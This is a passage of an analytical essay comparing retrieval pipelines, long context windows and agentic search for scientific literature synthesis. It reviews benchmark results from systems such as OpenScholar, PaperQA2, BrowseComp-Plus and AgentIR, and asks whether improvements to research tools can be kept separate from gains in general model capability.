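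Scientists then compared the systems' answers to 108 questions with answers that took other experts about an hour each to write. They preferred the answers from OpenScholar with GPT-4o to the experts' answers 70 percent of the time, and those from GPT-4o alone 32 percent of the time. OpenScholar's answers were 2.4 times as long as the experts', which could have swayed the evaluators. But when Asai and colleagues shortened 50 of them to roughly the experts' length, evaluators still rated 75 percent as better or equally good. Some evaluators objected that the cited papers were outdated or not the most important ones.

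These results show that retrieval works better than the model's memory. They don't compare retrieval with a long prompt, because "GPT-4o alone" received no papers, although its context window could have held about a dozen whole ones.

*Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) describes PaperQA2, a system from the research organization FutureHouse. Its agent chooses which step to take next and can search for papers, follow citations to and from the papers it has found, or gather evidence. When it gathers evidence, an embedding search picks 30 chunks, and a language model summarizes each one as it relates to the question and scores its relevance. Only the highest-scoring summaries go to the model that writes the answer.

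Skarlinski and colleagues tested PaperQA2 on LitQA2, a set of 248 multiple-choice biology questions whose answers appear in the body of a paper but not in its abstract. PaperQA2 answered 66.0 percent of all questions correctly, and its precision, the share correct among those it chose to answer, was 85.2 percent. Biologists who had a PhD or were studying for one, with about a week and any online tools they liked, answered 67.7 percent of all questions correctly, with a precision of 73.8 percent. The "superhuman" in the paper's title therefore applies to precision, not to the number of questions answered correctly.

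Summarizing the chunks was one of the most important steps, but it helped only with a strong model. When GPT-3.5 Turbo or Llama 3 70B wrote the summaries, accuracy was lower than with no summaries.

### Finding the papers

Search is still the weak point of these tools. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) tested how many of the works in a paper's reference list a system could find. A plain API search found at most about 15 percent, even with 100,000 results. Systems that added a deep-research step, in which a model conducts the search, all exceeded 80 percent within 10,000 results. The best of them found 51.9 percent within the first 1,000. These percentages are only a rough guide because human citation lists are not a ground truth, a caveat included in the paper's full title. Authors miss relevant papers and cite others out of habit.

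A long context window could help with the later part of such a search. A thousand abstracts of 194 words take up about 260,000 tokens, so a current model could read them all in one prompt and select the best. Lee and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro matched an embedding model at finding documents in a 128,000-token corpus, which suggests that a long-context model could replace a reranker here. But the thousand results would be missing nearly half of the reference list. Ten thousand abstracts would include over 80 percent of the list, but they take up 2.6 million tokens and don't fit in the window.

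A test with medical questions shows how much accuracy can depend on finding the right document. In *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering*, GPT-5 correctly answered 67.8 percent of questions drawn from systematic reviews from memory. It got 75.2 percent right with the top three abstracts from a PubMed search, and more than 90 percent with the abstract of the review behind the question. That abstract often nearly states the answer, so an ordinary search can't be expected to match this score every time. Still, the gap is at least twice the 7.4 points GPT-5 gained from the search. GPT-4o mini rose from 60.3 to 79.9 percent with the same PubMed search, overtaking GPT-5.

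Better general models also search better with the same tools. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) tested 57 agents on more than 2,400 research problems. The benchmark comes from Ai2, the nonprofit that co-developed OpenScholar, and includes a standard set of search tools that return only papers published before a fixed date. One agent uses ReAct, a simple loop in which a model alternates between reasoning and using tools. Switching its model from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5 raised its score for finding the right biology papers by 25.3 points. Ai2's specialized Asta Paper Finder still scored much higher than any ReAct agent at finding papers.

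### Reading a chosen set

Systematic reviews, which collect and combine all the evidence on a narrow question, cover an average of 20 to 72 documents depending on the field, according to *SLIDERS* (Joshi, Shethia and colleagues, 2026). At 10,000 tokens each, 72 papers total 720,000 tokens and fit in a million-token window. But the social science articles in *Context Selection for Hypothesis and Statistical Evidence Extraction from Full-Text Scientific Articles* (Koneru, Wu and Rajtmajer, 2026) average 18,268 tokens without abstracts and references, so the same window holds only about 54 of them.

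Full text and retrieval scored nearly the same on QASPER's questions about single papers. Koneru and colleagues compared them on a harder task, using 2,257 papers. Given a finding from the abstract, a model had to locate the corresponding hypothesis in the body of the paper, and then the statistical result that supported it. The model received either the whole paper, the 20 paragraphs that an embedding search ranked highest, or five paragraphs chosen by a specially trained retriever and a reranker. The table gives F1 scores from 0 to 1.

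| | Hypothesis, full text | Hypothesis, 20 paragraphs | Hypothesis, trained retriever | Statistics, full text | Statistics, 20 paragraphs | Statistics, trained retriever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| gpt-oss | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

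Retrieval helped every model find hypotheses. A paper returns to its main idea many times in the background, theory and discussion, so the full text contains many sentences that resemble the hypothesis. For statistics, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best with the full text, recovering 48 percent of the details. It recovered 39 percent with the trained retriever, probably because the retriever sometimes missed the paragraph with the result.

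The design favors retrieval somewhat. The sentence from the abstract is a ready-made query, and the annotations accept only one hypothesis per paper, although many papers have several. A model that finds another real hypothesis in the full text gets no credit. None of the four models was a flagship, and weaker models have more trouble with long prompts.

Neither a better retriever nor a longer context window would solve the second half of the task. Even when Koneru and colleagues gave the models the exact paragraph with the statistics, the average score was only 0.52. This may be partly because the researchers had removed all tables and figures, where papers often report such numbers.

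*Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025) also found that the benefit of full text depends on the model. Most of the weakest models were more accurate when they received only the studies' abstracts, by as much as 24.8 percent. The best models usually did better with the full papers, and DeepSeek R1 gained 4.8 percent.

SLIDERS, a system Joshi and colleagues built at Stanford, uses a small model to go through every chunk of text and record relevant details in a database, such as a study's sample size and the sentence that reports it. This avoids putting all the text in one prompt or relying on a search to select it. An agent then writes database queries to merge duplicates and settle contradictions, such as two different cohort sizes for the same study. The table compares SLIDERS with other methods, including Zhang and colleagues' recursive language model.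 Only the first three of the six benchmarks fit in GPT-4.1's million-token window.

| | FinanceBench | LOONG | OOLONG | BrowseComp-Plus | WikiCeleb100 | FinQ100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, retrieval | 62.7 | 54.4 | 11.3 | 20.7 | 31.4 | 5.0 |
| GPT-4.1, full text | 82.0 | 76.7 | 45.6 | – | – | – |
| Recursive, GPT-5 | 75.3 | 72.6 | 51.4 | 80.0 | 59.8 | 28.0 |
| SLIDERS, GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 78.6 | 64.7 | 90.0 | 78.9 | 55.2 |

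When the documents fit in the context window, full text scored 19 to 34 points higher than retrieval with the same reader model. On BrowseComp-Plus, where the documents didn't fit, simple retrieval returned no relevant document for 57 percent of the questions. Many of these questions require a detail from every document, as systematic reviews typically do. This is the worst case for retrieval that returns a fixed number of results (top-k).

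SLIDERS' lead over the recursive method is less certain, because Zhang and colleagues' own result on BrowseComp-Plus, with the same two OpenAI models, was slightly higher than SLIDERS' score. Most of the six benchmarks consist of company filings, web pages or artificial data. Joshi and colleagues' closest test to real evidence synthesis was MedEvidence, whose questions come from the conclusions of 100 systematic reviews. SLIDERS scored 71.5 on it and GPT-5 scored 66.2, but GPT-5 had only one call per question, so some of the difference may come from SLIDERS' extra computation.

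Retrieval can use more tokens than full text when a model fills in a review's evidence table. *OpenExtract* (2026) describes a tool for health reviews that treats each data field as a separate question and passes the three best 1,000-token chunks to the model. In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews* (2026), Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro extract 48 fields from each study of knee ligament surgery. At 3,000 tokens per field, OpenExtract's method would use 144,000 tokens per study. The whole paper might have 10,000 tokens, and a model could fill in all 48 fields in one call.

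### Tying each claim to a source

Language models invent references when they aren't given documents. In Asai and colleagues' test, 79 percent of the computer science papers and 95 percent of the biomedicine papers that GPT-4o cited from memory didn't exist. All the papers that OpenScholar's 8B model cited were real. This is a strong argument for giving the model documents, but not for retrieval in particular, because a long prompt would also supply real papers to cite.

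A model can cite a real paper that is the wrong one, or take the wrong result from the right paper. In one of Koneru and colleagues' examples, the correct evidence was that people described the basic mental states of outsiders less often than those of their own group, but the model returned the figures for complex mental states. The paper, the type of test and the sample size were all correct, so a reader who only glanced at the source might not notice the mistake.

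Citations often get worse as a model is given more text. When Asai and colleagues increased the number of passages, Llama 3.1 8B's citation F1 fell to as low as 10, although even 25 passages come to less than 10,000 tokens. The 8B model they had trained for the task and the larger Llama 3.1 70B stayed at around 40. GPT-5, a stronger model, also gave incomplete citations in Banerjee and colleagues' test with news articles. A retrieval pipeline at least makes errors easier to catch, because it can link a claim to a stored passage of 250 words rather than to a whole paper.

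Citation scores from different studies are hard to compare. In a blind comparison, experts checked statements from PaperQA2's articles about human genes and from the matching Wikipedia articles. The sources supported 86.1 percent of PaperQA2's cited statements and 71.2 percent of Wikipedia's. OpenScholar's lower scores, 40 to 48, come from an automatic check that also penalizes missing citations. The check works sentence by sentence, so it can count a sentence as unsupported when the right citation is in the next one.

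In a system with several agents, a citation can go wrong at any stage. One agent may misread a page, and another may attach a claim to the wrong source while writing the report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) proposes a way to locate such mistakes. The method samples sentences from each agent's output, discards those that need no citation, and checks the rest against what that agent had received, which separates the agent's own mistakes from those it passed on.

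### Asta and the deep-research products

Current research assistants still use retrieval. The survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes products from OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and Elicit and finds that such agents increasingly share one design, a loop of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesizing. OpenScholar, which *Nature* has since accepted, led to the report generator in Ai2's research assistant Asta, according to Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026). Ai2 is also developing DR Tulu, which searches in several steps to write longer reports.

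In 2025, Asta v0, which hands tasks to specialized agents, led AstaBench with an overall score of 53.0 percent, while the best ReAct agent, using GPT-5, scored 44.0 percent. Ai2's *AstaBench update* (2026) reports that by April 2026, a ReAct agent with Claude Opus 4.7 had reached 58.0 percent at an average cost of $3.54 per problem, and one with GPT-5.5 had reached 52.9 percent at $1.61. Much of the improvement came from programming tasks and complete research projects, and scores for understanding the literature rose only moderately.

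A simple agent with a newer model has thus overtaken the specialized system overall, but the ReAct agents still relied on retrieval, searching Ai2's collection of papers with Ai2's tools. In Bragg and colleagues' 2025 results, the specialized products Asta Scholar QA, Elicit and SciSpace Deep Review still had an advantage on long answers to computer science questions, each scoring about 85 percent or more. Their lead came from their citations. The other commercial products did at most slightly better than the best ReAct agent.

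Rankings of finished products can't isolate the effect of a longer context window or a better retriever, because products such as Elicit and OpenAI Deep Research also differ in which papers they can access, how they rank them, which model writes the answer and how much computation they use. Bragg and colleagues note a similar problem with earlier benchmarks, where an agent may have won because it had a better source of information. Their standard tools solve this problem for the ReAct agents but not for commercial products, which use their own search.

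Results also depend on the test, which developers usually choose themselves. On OpenScholar's computer science questions, PaperQA2, which used GPT-4o, scored 45.6, while GPT-4o without any documents scored 45.0. Asai and colleagues acknowledge that they could give PaperQA2 only open-access papers. FutureHouse had designed PaperQA2 using its own benchmark, LitQA2, but PaperQA2 did about as well on 101 questions written after most of the design work.

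*DRBench Pro* (2026) collects published scores in which the ranking of the large companies' products changes from one benchmark to the next. On DeepResearch Bench II, OpenAI's o3 product recalled 40.0 percent of the expected information and Google's Gemini 3 Pro product recalled 39.1 percent. On the conceptually broad questions of ResearchRubrics, Google's product scored 56.5 percent and OpenAI's scored 53.1 percent.

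A data extraction tool can get a perfect score because the test was easy. In October 2026, Challener and O'Horo's *Comment on "Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System"* criticized a trial that had reported 100 percent accuracy for extracting data from infectious disease studies. The tool gave o3 only the first 10,000 characters of each paper and asked for items such as the place, the time and a short summary. These items could all be found in the abstract, and none was a measured effect.

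## Whether research support moves from separate tools into the model

In Ai2's April 2026 results, a simple agent with a newer model overtook a specialized research system. That fits a wider prediction, that general models will absorb the work of research tools. For long context windows, the argument has five steps:

1. The collections that researchers need come to fit in the context window.
2. Models answer from the full text at least as well as from retrieved passages.
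3. Prices fall until the full text is also the cheaper choice.
4. A separate retrieval tool then adds little.
5. From that point on, better research support requires a better general model.

By token count, the first premise holds for the few dozen papers in a typical systematic review but fails for the literature as a whole, since OpenScholar's index alone would fill 78,000 context windows. The second premise is roughly true of strong models and short collections, based on head-to-head comparisons and tests such as LOFT. Price lists indicate that the third is true of small collections that users query often.

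The fourth step needs different evidence. Even if a collection doesn't fit in the context window, a retrieval tool might lose its value because models become so good at searching that any tool will do. Testing this requires experiments that change only the tool or only the model. In January 2025, *Long Context vs. RAG for LLMs* reported such experiments for a single search, but agents now search dozens of times per question. The fifth step also assumes that improving a model's handling of long text always improves the model generally, so it depends on how long-context training affects other abilities.

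### Swapping the retriever and swapping the agent

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark *BrowseComp-Plus* for such swaps. Zhang and colleagues drew their 1,000-document samples from it. It has 830 questions and a fixed collection of 100,195 web pages, which average 5,179 words each and total about 690 million tokens. Student annotators spent more than 400 hours checking which pages contain the evidence, about six pages per question. Most of the other pages turned up in web searches for parts of the questions and seem relevant but lack the evidence.

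Every agent used the same search tool, which returned the first 512 tokens of the five best matches. The table gives the share of correct answers with BM25 keyword search and with an 8-billion-parameter embedding model. The last column, calculated from these scores, is the share of wrong answers that the better retriever eliminated.

| Agent | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Gain in points | Errors eliminated |
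|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% | 6.9 | 7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 20.8 | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | 20.6 | 24% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 28.7% | 42.9% | 14.2 | 20% |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 14.2 | 28% |
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 14.2 | 32% |

A better retriever raised GPT-5's score by 14 points. Replacing Qwen3-32B with GPT-5 as the agent, with the embedding model held fixed, raised the score by 60 points, from 10.4 to 70.1 percent. That gap reflects Qwen3-32B's weakness at this task as much as the importance of agents in general. Going from o3 to GPT-5 added less than 7 points, half as much as the better retriever did.

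Whether a better retriever helps stronger agents less depends on the measure. It adds the most accuracy points for mid-level agents and fewer for stronger ones, but it removes the largest share of remaining errors for GPT-5. It also raised the share of GPT-5's citations that pointed to real evidence from 72 to 83 percent, while GPT-5 made slightly fewer searches.

Chen and colleagues then put all the pages with evidence directly into the prompt. GPT-4.1 answered 93.5 percent correctly and Qwen3-32B 83.3 percent, a gap of 10 points, compared with 25 when the models had to search. Qwen3-32B can read the evidence well enough, but it searched less than once per question on average, while GPT-5 searched about 22 times. With the same retriever, raising the reasoning effort of a smaller model, gpt-oss-20B, from low to high increased its searches per question from 2 to 24 and its accuracy from 13.4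 to 34.6 percent.

A tool for opening whole pages raised GPT-4.1's score by 8 points and that of Qwen3-32B, which rarely used it, by just over 1. Weaker models had also performed worst with compaction. Some gains from tools therefore appear only when a model is good enough to use them.

### One new retriever, three agents

Much the same group later designed a retriever for agents, described in *AgentIR* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026). It reads the reasoning that an agent writes before each search, which ordinary retrievers don't use. In one example, an agent is looking for a musician with a certain award and a famous track made in a studio's back room. It searches for "backroom studio early 2010s euphoric", and an ordinary retriever returns pages about video game studios. The agent's reasoning mentions a composer, a Grammy and progressive house music, so a retriever that reads it along with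 the query has far more to match.

The researchers fine-tuned an embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-4B, on 5,238 examples, each containing reasoning, a query and a relevant document. They then connected the fine-tuned model to three agents without retraining the agents.

| Agent | Original retriever | AgentIR-4B | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 48.7% | 66.3% | 17.6 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 47.6% | 67.0% | 19.4 |
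| GLM-4.7 | 50.5% | 64.7% | 14.2 |

gpt-oss-120B gained more than Tongyi DeepResearch, which supplied the training examples, as one would hope if the search tool is separable from the agent. But the three agents were about equally good to begin with, so the experiment doesn't show whether a much stronger agent would gain as much. The method also requires the search tool to have access to the agent's reasoning.

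### What stronger agents still gain

Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, asked whether keyword search is enough for a capable agent. They changed BM25's constants, raising *k*₁ from the usual value of about 1 to 25. This suits long web pages because ten occurrences of a word in a page of average length then count 7.4 times as much as one, instead of less than twice as much. Their tool also lets the agent browse a ranking of up to 1,000 pages, whereas the original tool returned five.

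With these changes, GPT-5 answered 74.6 percent correctly, compared with 58.3 percent for the original BM25 agent and 73.0 percent for the one with the embedding model. Much of the 14-point gap between retrievers in 2025 therefore came from settings. The result supports the view that a strong agent can manage with a simple retriever, but it equally supports the opposite view that tools still matter, since GPT-5 gained 16 points from adjustments to BM25 and the software around it.

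Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, went further and removed the retriever. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 69.0 percent with an embedding index and 80.0 percent when it searched the raw files with grep and other command-line programs, and the cost of all 830 questions fell from $1,440 to $1,016. The second version ran in Claude Code, which manages context in its own way, so removing the index may not account for the whole difference. In a test with the much smaller GPT-5.4 nano, the agent without an index found only half as many of the pages containing the answer as the agent with one, but it scored 73 percent to the other's 45. Once it had found one useful page, it could search within it.

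This advantage depended on the size of the collection. When Li and colleagues doubled the number of documents to 200,000, Claude's accuracy fell by 13.6 points and it needed more than twice as many tool calls. At 400,000 documents it scored 37.5 percent. *BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026) used the same 500 questions as a company's document collection grew, and found that BM25 took the lead at about 10 million tokens and kept it at every larger size where the methods could be compared.

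The same pattern appears with a better search tool. CORE (Vuong, Pham and colleagues, 2026) searches passages of about 1,000 tokens, because a retriever needs context to match well, but returns only the best tenth or so of each passage. The agent can request the surrounding text, and CORE replaces any snippet it has already shown with a short reference. The table compares CORE with OpenResearcher, another set of search tools. Both used the same index, but only CORE reranked the results.

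| Correct answers | Documents | GPT-5.4, OpenResearcher | GPT-5.4, CORE | Qwen3.8-27B, OpenResearcher | Qwen3.8-27B, CORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | 100,000 | 91.5% | 94.9% | 80.7% | 87.1% |
| Wikipedia questions | 6 million | 42.7% | 51.3% | 25.9% | 34.1% |
| ClimbMix web pages | 553 million | 56.1% | 68.4% | 22.8% | 35.1% |

GPT-5.4 has almost solved the original benchmark, and the tool makes little difference there. The advantage of using CORE grows to 8.6 points on Wikipedia and 12.3 on the largest collection. The 12.3-point lead is 7 of 57 questions, and each collection has its own questions, so collection size may not be the only cause of the growth. With Qwen3.8-27B, a third set of tools, Tongyi DeepResearch's, came within one question of CORE on the largest collection. Still, if a model were making the tool redundant, the lead would probably be small on every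 collection.

Newer models also lose accuracy when parts of their search tool are missing. In *When Connectivity Misleads* (2026), GPT-6-Luna correctly answered 93 of 100 BrowseComp-Plus questions with a tool that maps links between documents and lets the agent explore outward from a useful document. Removing either feature lowered the score to 83, and removing both lowered it to 80. *JevGPT* (2026) also reports that better retrieval made GPT-5.6 Terra more accurate.

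Stronger agents, however, do better partly because they find more evidence. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) compared agents on the same 830 questions. Controlling for how much of the evidence each agent had found removed 56 to 60 percent of the stronger agents' lead over gpt-oss-120B. This is a correlation, and an agent that understands a question better will both search and answer better. But the result is consistent with the experiment in which the prompt already contained the evidence.

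### A larger index in place of a larger model

An older line of work tested the reverse, whether a tool can replace general capability. In *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, Shao, He and colleagues (2024) built MassiveDS, an index of 1.4 trillion tokens of web pages, books, papers and code. For each question, the model received the three best 256-word chunks.

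On two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 retrieving from an index of fewer than 100 billion tokens beat the 13-billion-parameter version without retrieval. With the full index, the smaller model's TriviaQA score rose from 64.1 to 77.0. Indexing also takes much less computation than training. The embedding model had 177 million parameters and processed each token once. Training a 7-billion-parameter model takes roughly 120 times as much computation per token, including the usual factor of three for the extra work of adjusting the parameters.

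The index did not substitute for model size on questions that required reasoning. The same model gained only 3.5 points on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and 2.8 on medical exams, and a small model with the index did not catch up with a larger one on either. Pythia, a family of weaker models, stayed near chance on both however large the index was. Shao and colleagues suspect that the index lacked suitable textbooks, which may explain part of the shortfall.

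These models could search only once. They show that an index can replace the facts a larger model would have memorized, but not that it can replace the larger model itself. The distinction matters for research support because finding a reported number is mostly recall, while judging whether two studies contradict each other is mostly reasoning.

### Training a model to use long inputs

*LongR* compared retrieval with the alternative that the absorption argument predicts, which is to train the model itself to use long documents. During training, the model reasons about a document and quotes passages as it goes. It earns a reward for the right answer and a further reward for useful quotations. For a quoted passage *s*, a question *x* and a document *c*, the further reward is

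$$r(s)=1-\frac{\mathcal{L}(s\mid x,c)}{\mathcal{L}(s)}$$

where 𝓛 is the average surprise per token, measured by a small separate model. If a passage is hard to predict without the document and easy with it, the reward is close to 1. A commonplace sentence is fairly predictable either way and earns little.

The table gives scores on LongBench v2 for Qwen3-8B, by length of document.

| | All | Under 32,000 tokens | 32,000–128,000 | Over 128,000 |
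|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released model, full text | 33.0 | 36.2 | 29.4 | 35.0 |
| Released model with simple retrieval | 34.6 | 38.5 | 28.8 | 39.8 |
| Training with answer rewards only | 32.8 | 38.1 | 28.8 | 32.3 |
| LongR training | 36.2 | 38.8 | 32.7 | 39.1 |

Retrieval added 1.6 points to the released model's score, or about 8 of the 503 questions, and LongR training added 3.2 points, or about 16 questions. The trained model's score ranged from 35.8 to 37.8 with different random seeds. The paper's headline gain of more than 9 points is measured from an intermediate version of the model that scored 26.6, well below the released one. Retrieval might have added more than 1.6 points if the model's reasoning mode had been on, as it was in the full-text run.

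Retrieval did as well as the training on the longest documents, and the trained model's advantage came almost entirely from documents of medium length. The comparison did not include the trained model with retrieval. The training counts as a substitute for retrieval only if retrieval adds less to the trained model than the 1.6 points it added to the released one. LongR therefore shows that training can compete with a simple pipeline in an 8-billion-parameter model, but not whether it makes the pipeline redundant.

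### Spillover from long-context training

If long-context training improved only the handling of long documents, a funder could treat it much like a tool. In *Longer Context, Deeper Thinking*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether it also improves a model's performance in mathematics. They took Llama 3 8B, which has a window of 8,000 tokens, and changed a constant in the formula that encodes token positions. Multiplying the constant by 16 raised the length of text the model could use from about 9,000 to 32,000 tokens, while multiplying it by 64 raised it only to 17,000. They then fine-tuned all the versions on the same worked solutions to math problems.

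Scores on math tests tended to rise and fall with the model's ability to use long text. This is more convincing evidence of a link than a plain upward trend, which could reflect some other effect of the larger constant. In a second experiment, the context of Qwen2.5-Math-7B was extended before fine-tuning. Its score rose from 85.0 to 88.7 on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and from 15 to 28 percent on the harder AIME.

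The problems are only a few sentences long, but the training solutions ran to as many as 16,000 tokens. Models that failed often repeated themselves or incorrectly recalled an expression from earlier in their own work. A model that can keep track of a long document can apparently also keep track of a long argument.

Yang and colleagues also compared published models with windows of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, which is much weaker evidence. The 128,000-token models averaged 6 points higher on AIME, but their scores ranged from 15 to 75 percent and they had been trained differently. LongR's improvement on shorter documents, from 31.5 to 38.8 for the intermediate model, does not demonstrate spillover either, because training with answer rewards alone raised that score to 38.1.

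Long tasks are a likely second channel. An agent's searches and notes accumulate in its context, and with CORE on the Wikipedia questions, GPT-5.4's context typically peaked at 257,000 tokens. A model that makes better use of a long history should be able to work longer before it loses track of the task, whether that is a literature review or a cyberattack. But a long context window isn't essential for this, since compaction reduced the performance of Nvidia's strongest agents only slightly on programming problems.

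Improving the context window is therefore a poor way to pursue differential development. If a foundation paid to improve how a model reads full biosecurity papers, the model would probably get better at mathematics too, judging by the evidence from small models. With a closed model, only the developer could do the work, and every customer would normally get the improvement at once. A foundation could still justify the funding on the grounds that developers will lengthen and improve their windows anyway, but then its money would change little.

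The direct evidence for spillover is limited to mathematics and to models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The spillover may be smaller in flagship models, which already get extensive training on both long documents and long reasoning.

### Window, tools or skill at searching

The case that the context window will absorb separate research tools is strongest where people work with a few dozen documents, which covers a lot of ordinary research. The first three premises mostly hold there, at least for users who query the same documents often. In *When Retrieval Succeeds and Fails*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that retrieval's advantage shrinks as models grow more capable, though they see a lasting need for it in knowledge-heavy work, for private data and for recent information.

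Those exceptions favor retrieval over a model that has memorized more, but they matter less against a model with a longer window, because a user can paste private or recent documents into a prompt as easily as any others, provided they fit. The serious objection to relying on the window is scale. Holding the BrowseComp-Plus collection in the cache of the 80-layer model described earlier would take about 227 terabytes, and OpenScholar's collection is a hundred times as large.

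Size is also the first reason to expect separate tools to persist. Another is that a pipeline can add a new paper without reprocessing the rest. Before searching, a pipeline can also exclude files that a user isn't allowed to read, which matters in companies and hospitals. With a shared prompt, the operator would need a separate version for each set of permissions. A further advantage is that a pipeline can cite short stored passages.

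For these reasons, somebody will keep running a retrieval system. But improving it may not be worthwhile, since a strong agent might need only a mediocre index with good access controls.

A deeper objection is that modern retrievers are language models too. The Qwen3 embedding models come from the same family as the general Qwen3 models, and larger versions retrieve better. When Chen and colleagues searched with the whole question, the top five results contained 6.2 percent of the evidence with the 0.6-billion-parameter version and 14.5 percent with the 8-billion-parameter version. If retrievers improve because general models do, funding them separately only brings the improvements sooner.

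But the dependence is mostly one-way. AgentIR trained a small existing model on a few thousand examples, which did not improve any general model. A good retriever also doesn't have to be large. According to its developer, LightOn (2026), a retriever with 149 million parameters led the BrowseComp-Plus rankings in March 2026 with 87.6 percent, although such a score also depends on the agent. BM25, which competes well once tuned, contains no language model.

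The model could also absorb research support by becoming better at searching. On this view, the length of the window and the quality of the index hardly matter, because a capable agent will try another query, notice a useful name and follow it up. The gap between Qwen3-32B and GPT-5 supports this view, as does Claude's success with grep. If it is right, the outlook for differential development is no better than if the context window absorbed research support, because planning, persistence and revising a wrong guess are among the most general abilities.

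The behavior of agents in large collections counts against this position. Claude with grep was excellent at 100,000 documents and poor at 400,000, and GPT-5.4 gained more from a better tool on the larger collections than on the smallest. A skilled searcher can make up for a weak tool if a few dozen attempts are enough to find something useful, but in the scientific literature they often won't be. Future agents could run thousands of searches instead, but a better index would then save money even if it no longer improved accuracy.

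### What separability requires

Calling something a separate tool because it runs as separate software isn't enough. Let *a*(*m*, *T*) be the score of model *m* with tool *T* on research questions, and *u*(*m*, *T*) its score on unrelated tasks such as programming. Replacing *T* with an improved tool *T*′ is a separable gain if, across a wide range of models,

$$a(m,T')-a(m,T)>0\qquad\text{and}\qquad u(m,T')-u(m,T)\approx 0$$

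The first condition rules out improvements that work with only one model and become useless when that model's next version is released. The second rules out gains in general capability.

| Change | Gain on research questions or long documents | Tested with | Alters the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentIR instead of its base retriever | 14 to 19 points | Three open-weight agents | No |
| CORE instead of OpenResearcher, 100,000 documents | 0.2 to 6.4 points | GPT-5.4 and two open-weight agents | No |
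| Files and grep instead of an embedding index | 11 and 28 points | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 nano | No |
| LongR instead of answer rewards only | 3.4 and 5.0 points | Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, each retrained | Yes |

The benchmarks and baselines differ, so the sizes of the gains aren't comparable. AgentIR has the best record on the first condition. CORE's gain with the Tongyi agent was only 0.2 points over OpenResearcher, but the same agent gained 17.5 points when the full version of CORE replaced plain embedding search. How much a tool adds depends on both the model and what the tool replaces.

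None of these studies measured the second condition. A retriever meets it almost automatically, since it leaves the model unchanged and doesn't help with tasks that involve no documents. It is less clear whether the software around the model does. About half of CORE's 17.5-point gain came from letting the agent reopen earlier sources and from removing repetition, and similar ways of managing context could help an agent with any long task. Claude Code is an extreme example, since it was built for writing software but also turned out to be good at research questions. A funder who wants separable gains should therefore prefer retrievers, indexes and well-prepared collections to general software for running agents.

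Testing one improved retriever with each new generation of models for two or three years would be more informative than any of these results. It would show whether the retriever's gain on research questions lasts, provided the collections were large enough to keep the newest agents from scoring 95 percent no matter which tool they used.

A tool that meets both conditions could still be unsafe. A retriever that finds obscure papers on vaccine design will also find ones on making a virus more transmissible. The funder can choose which collection to index and who may search it, but once the retriever is public, anyone can use it to search other documents.
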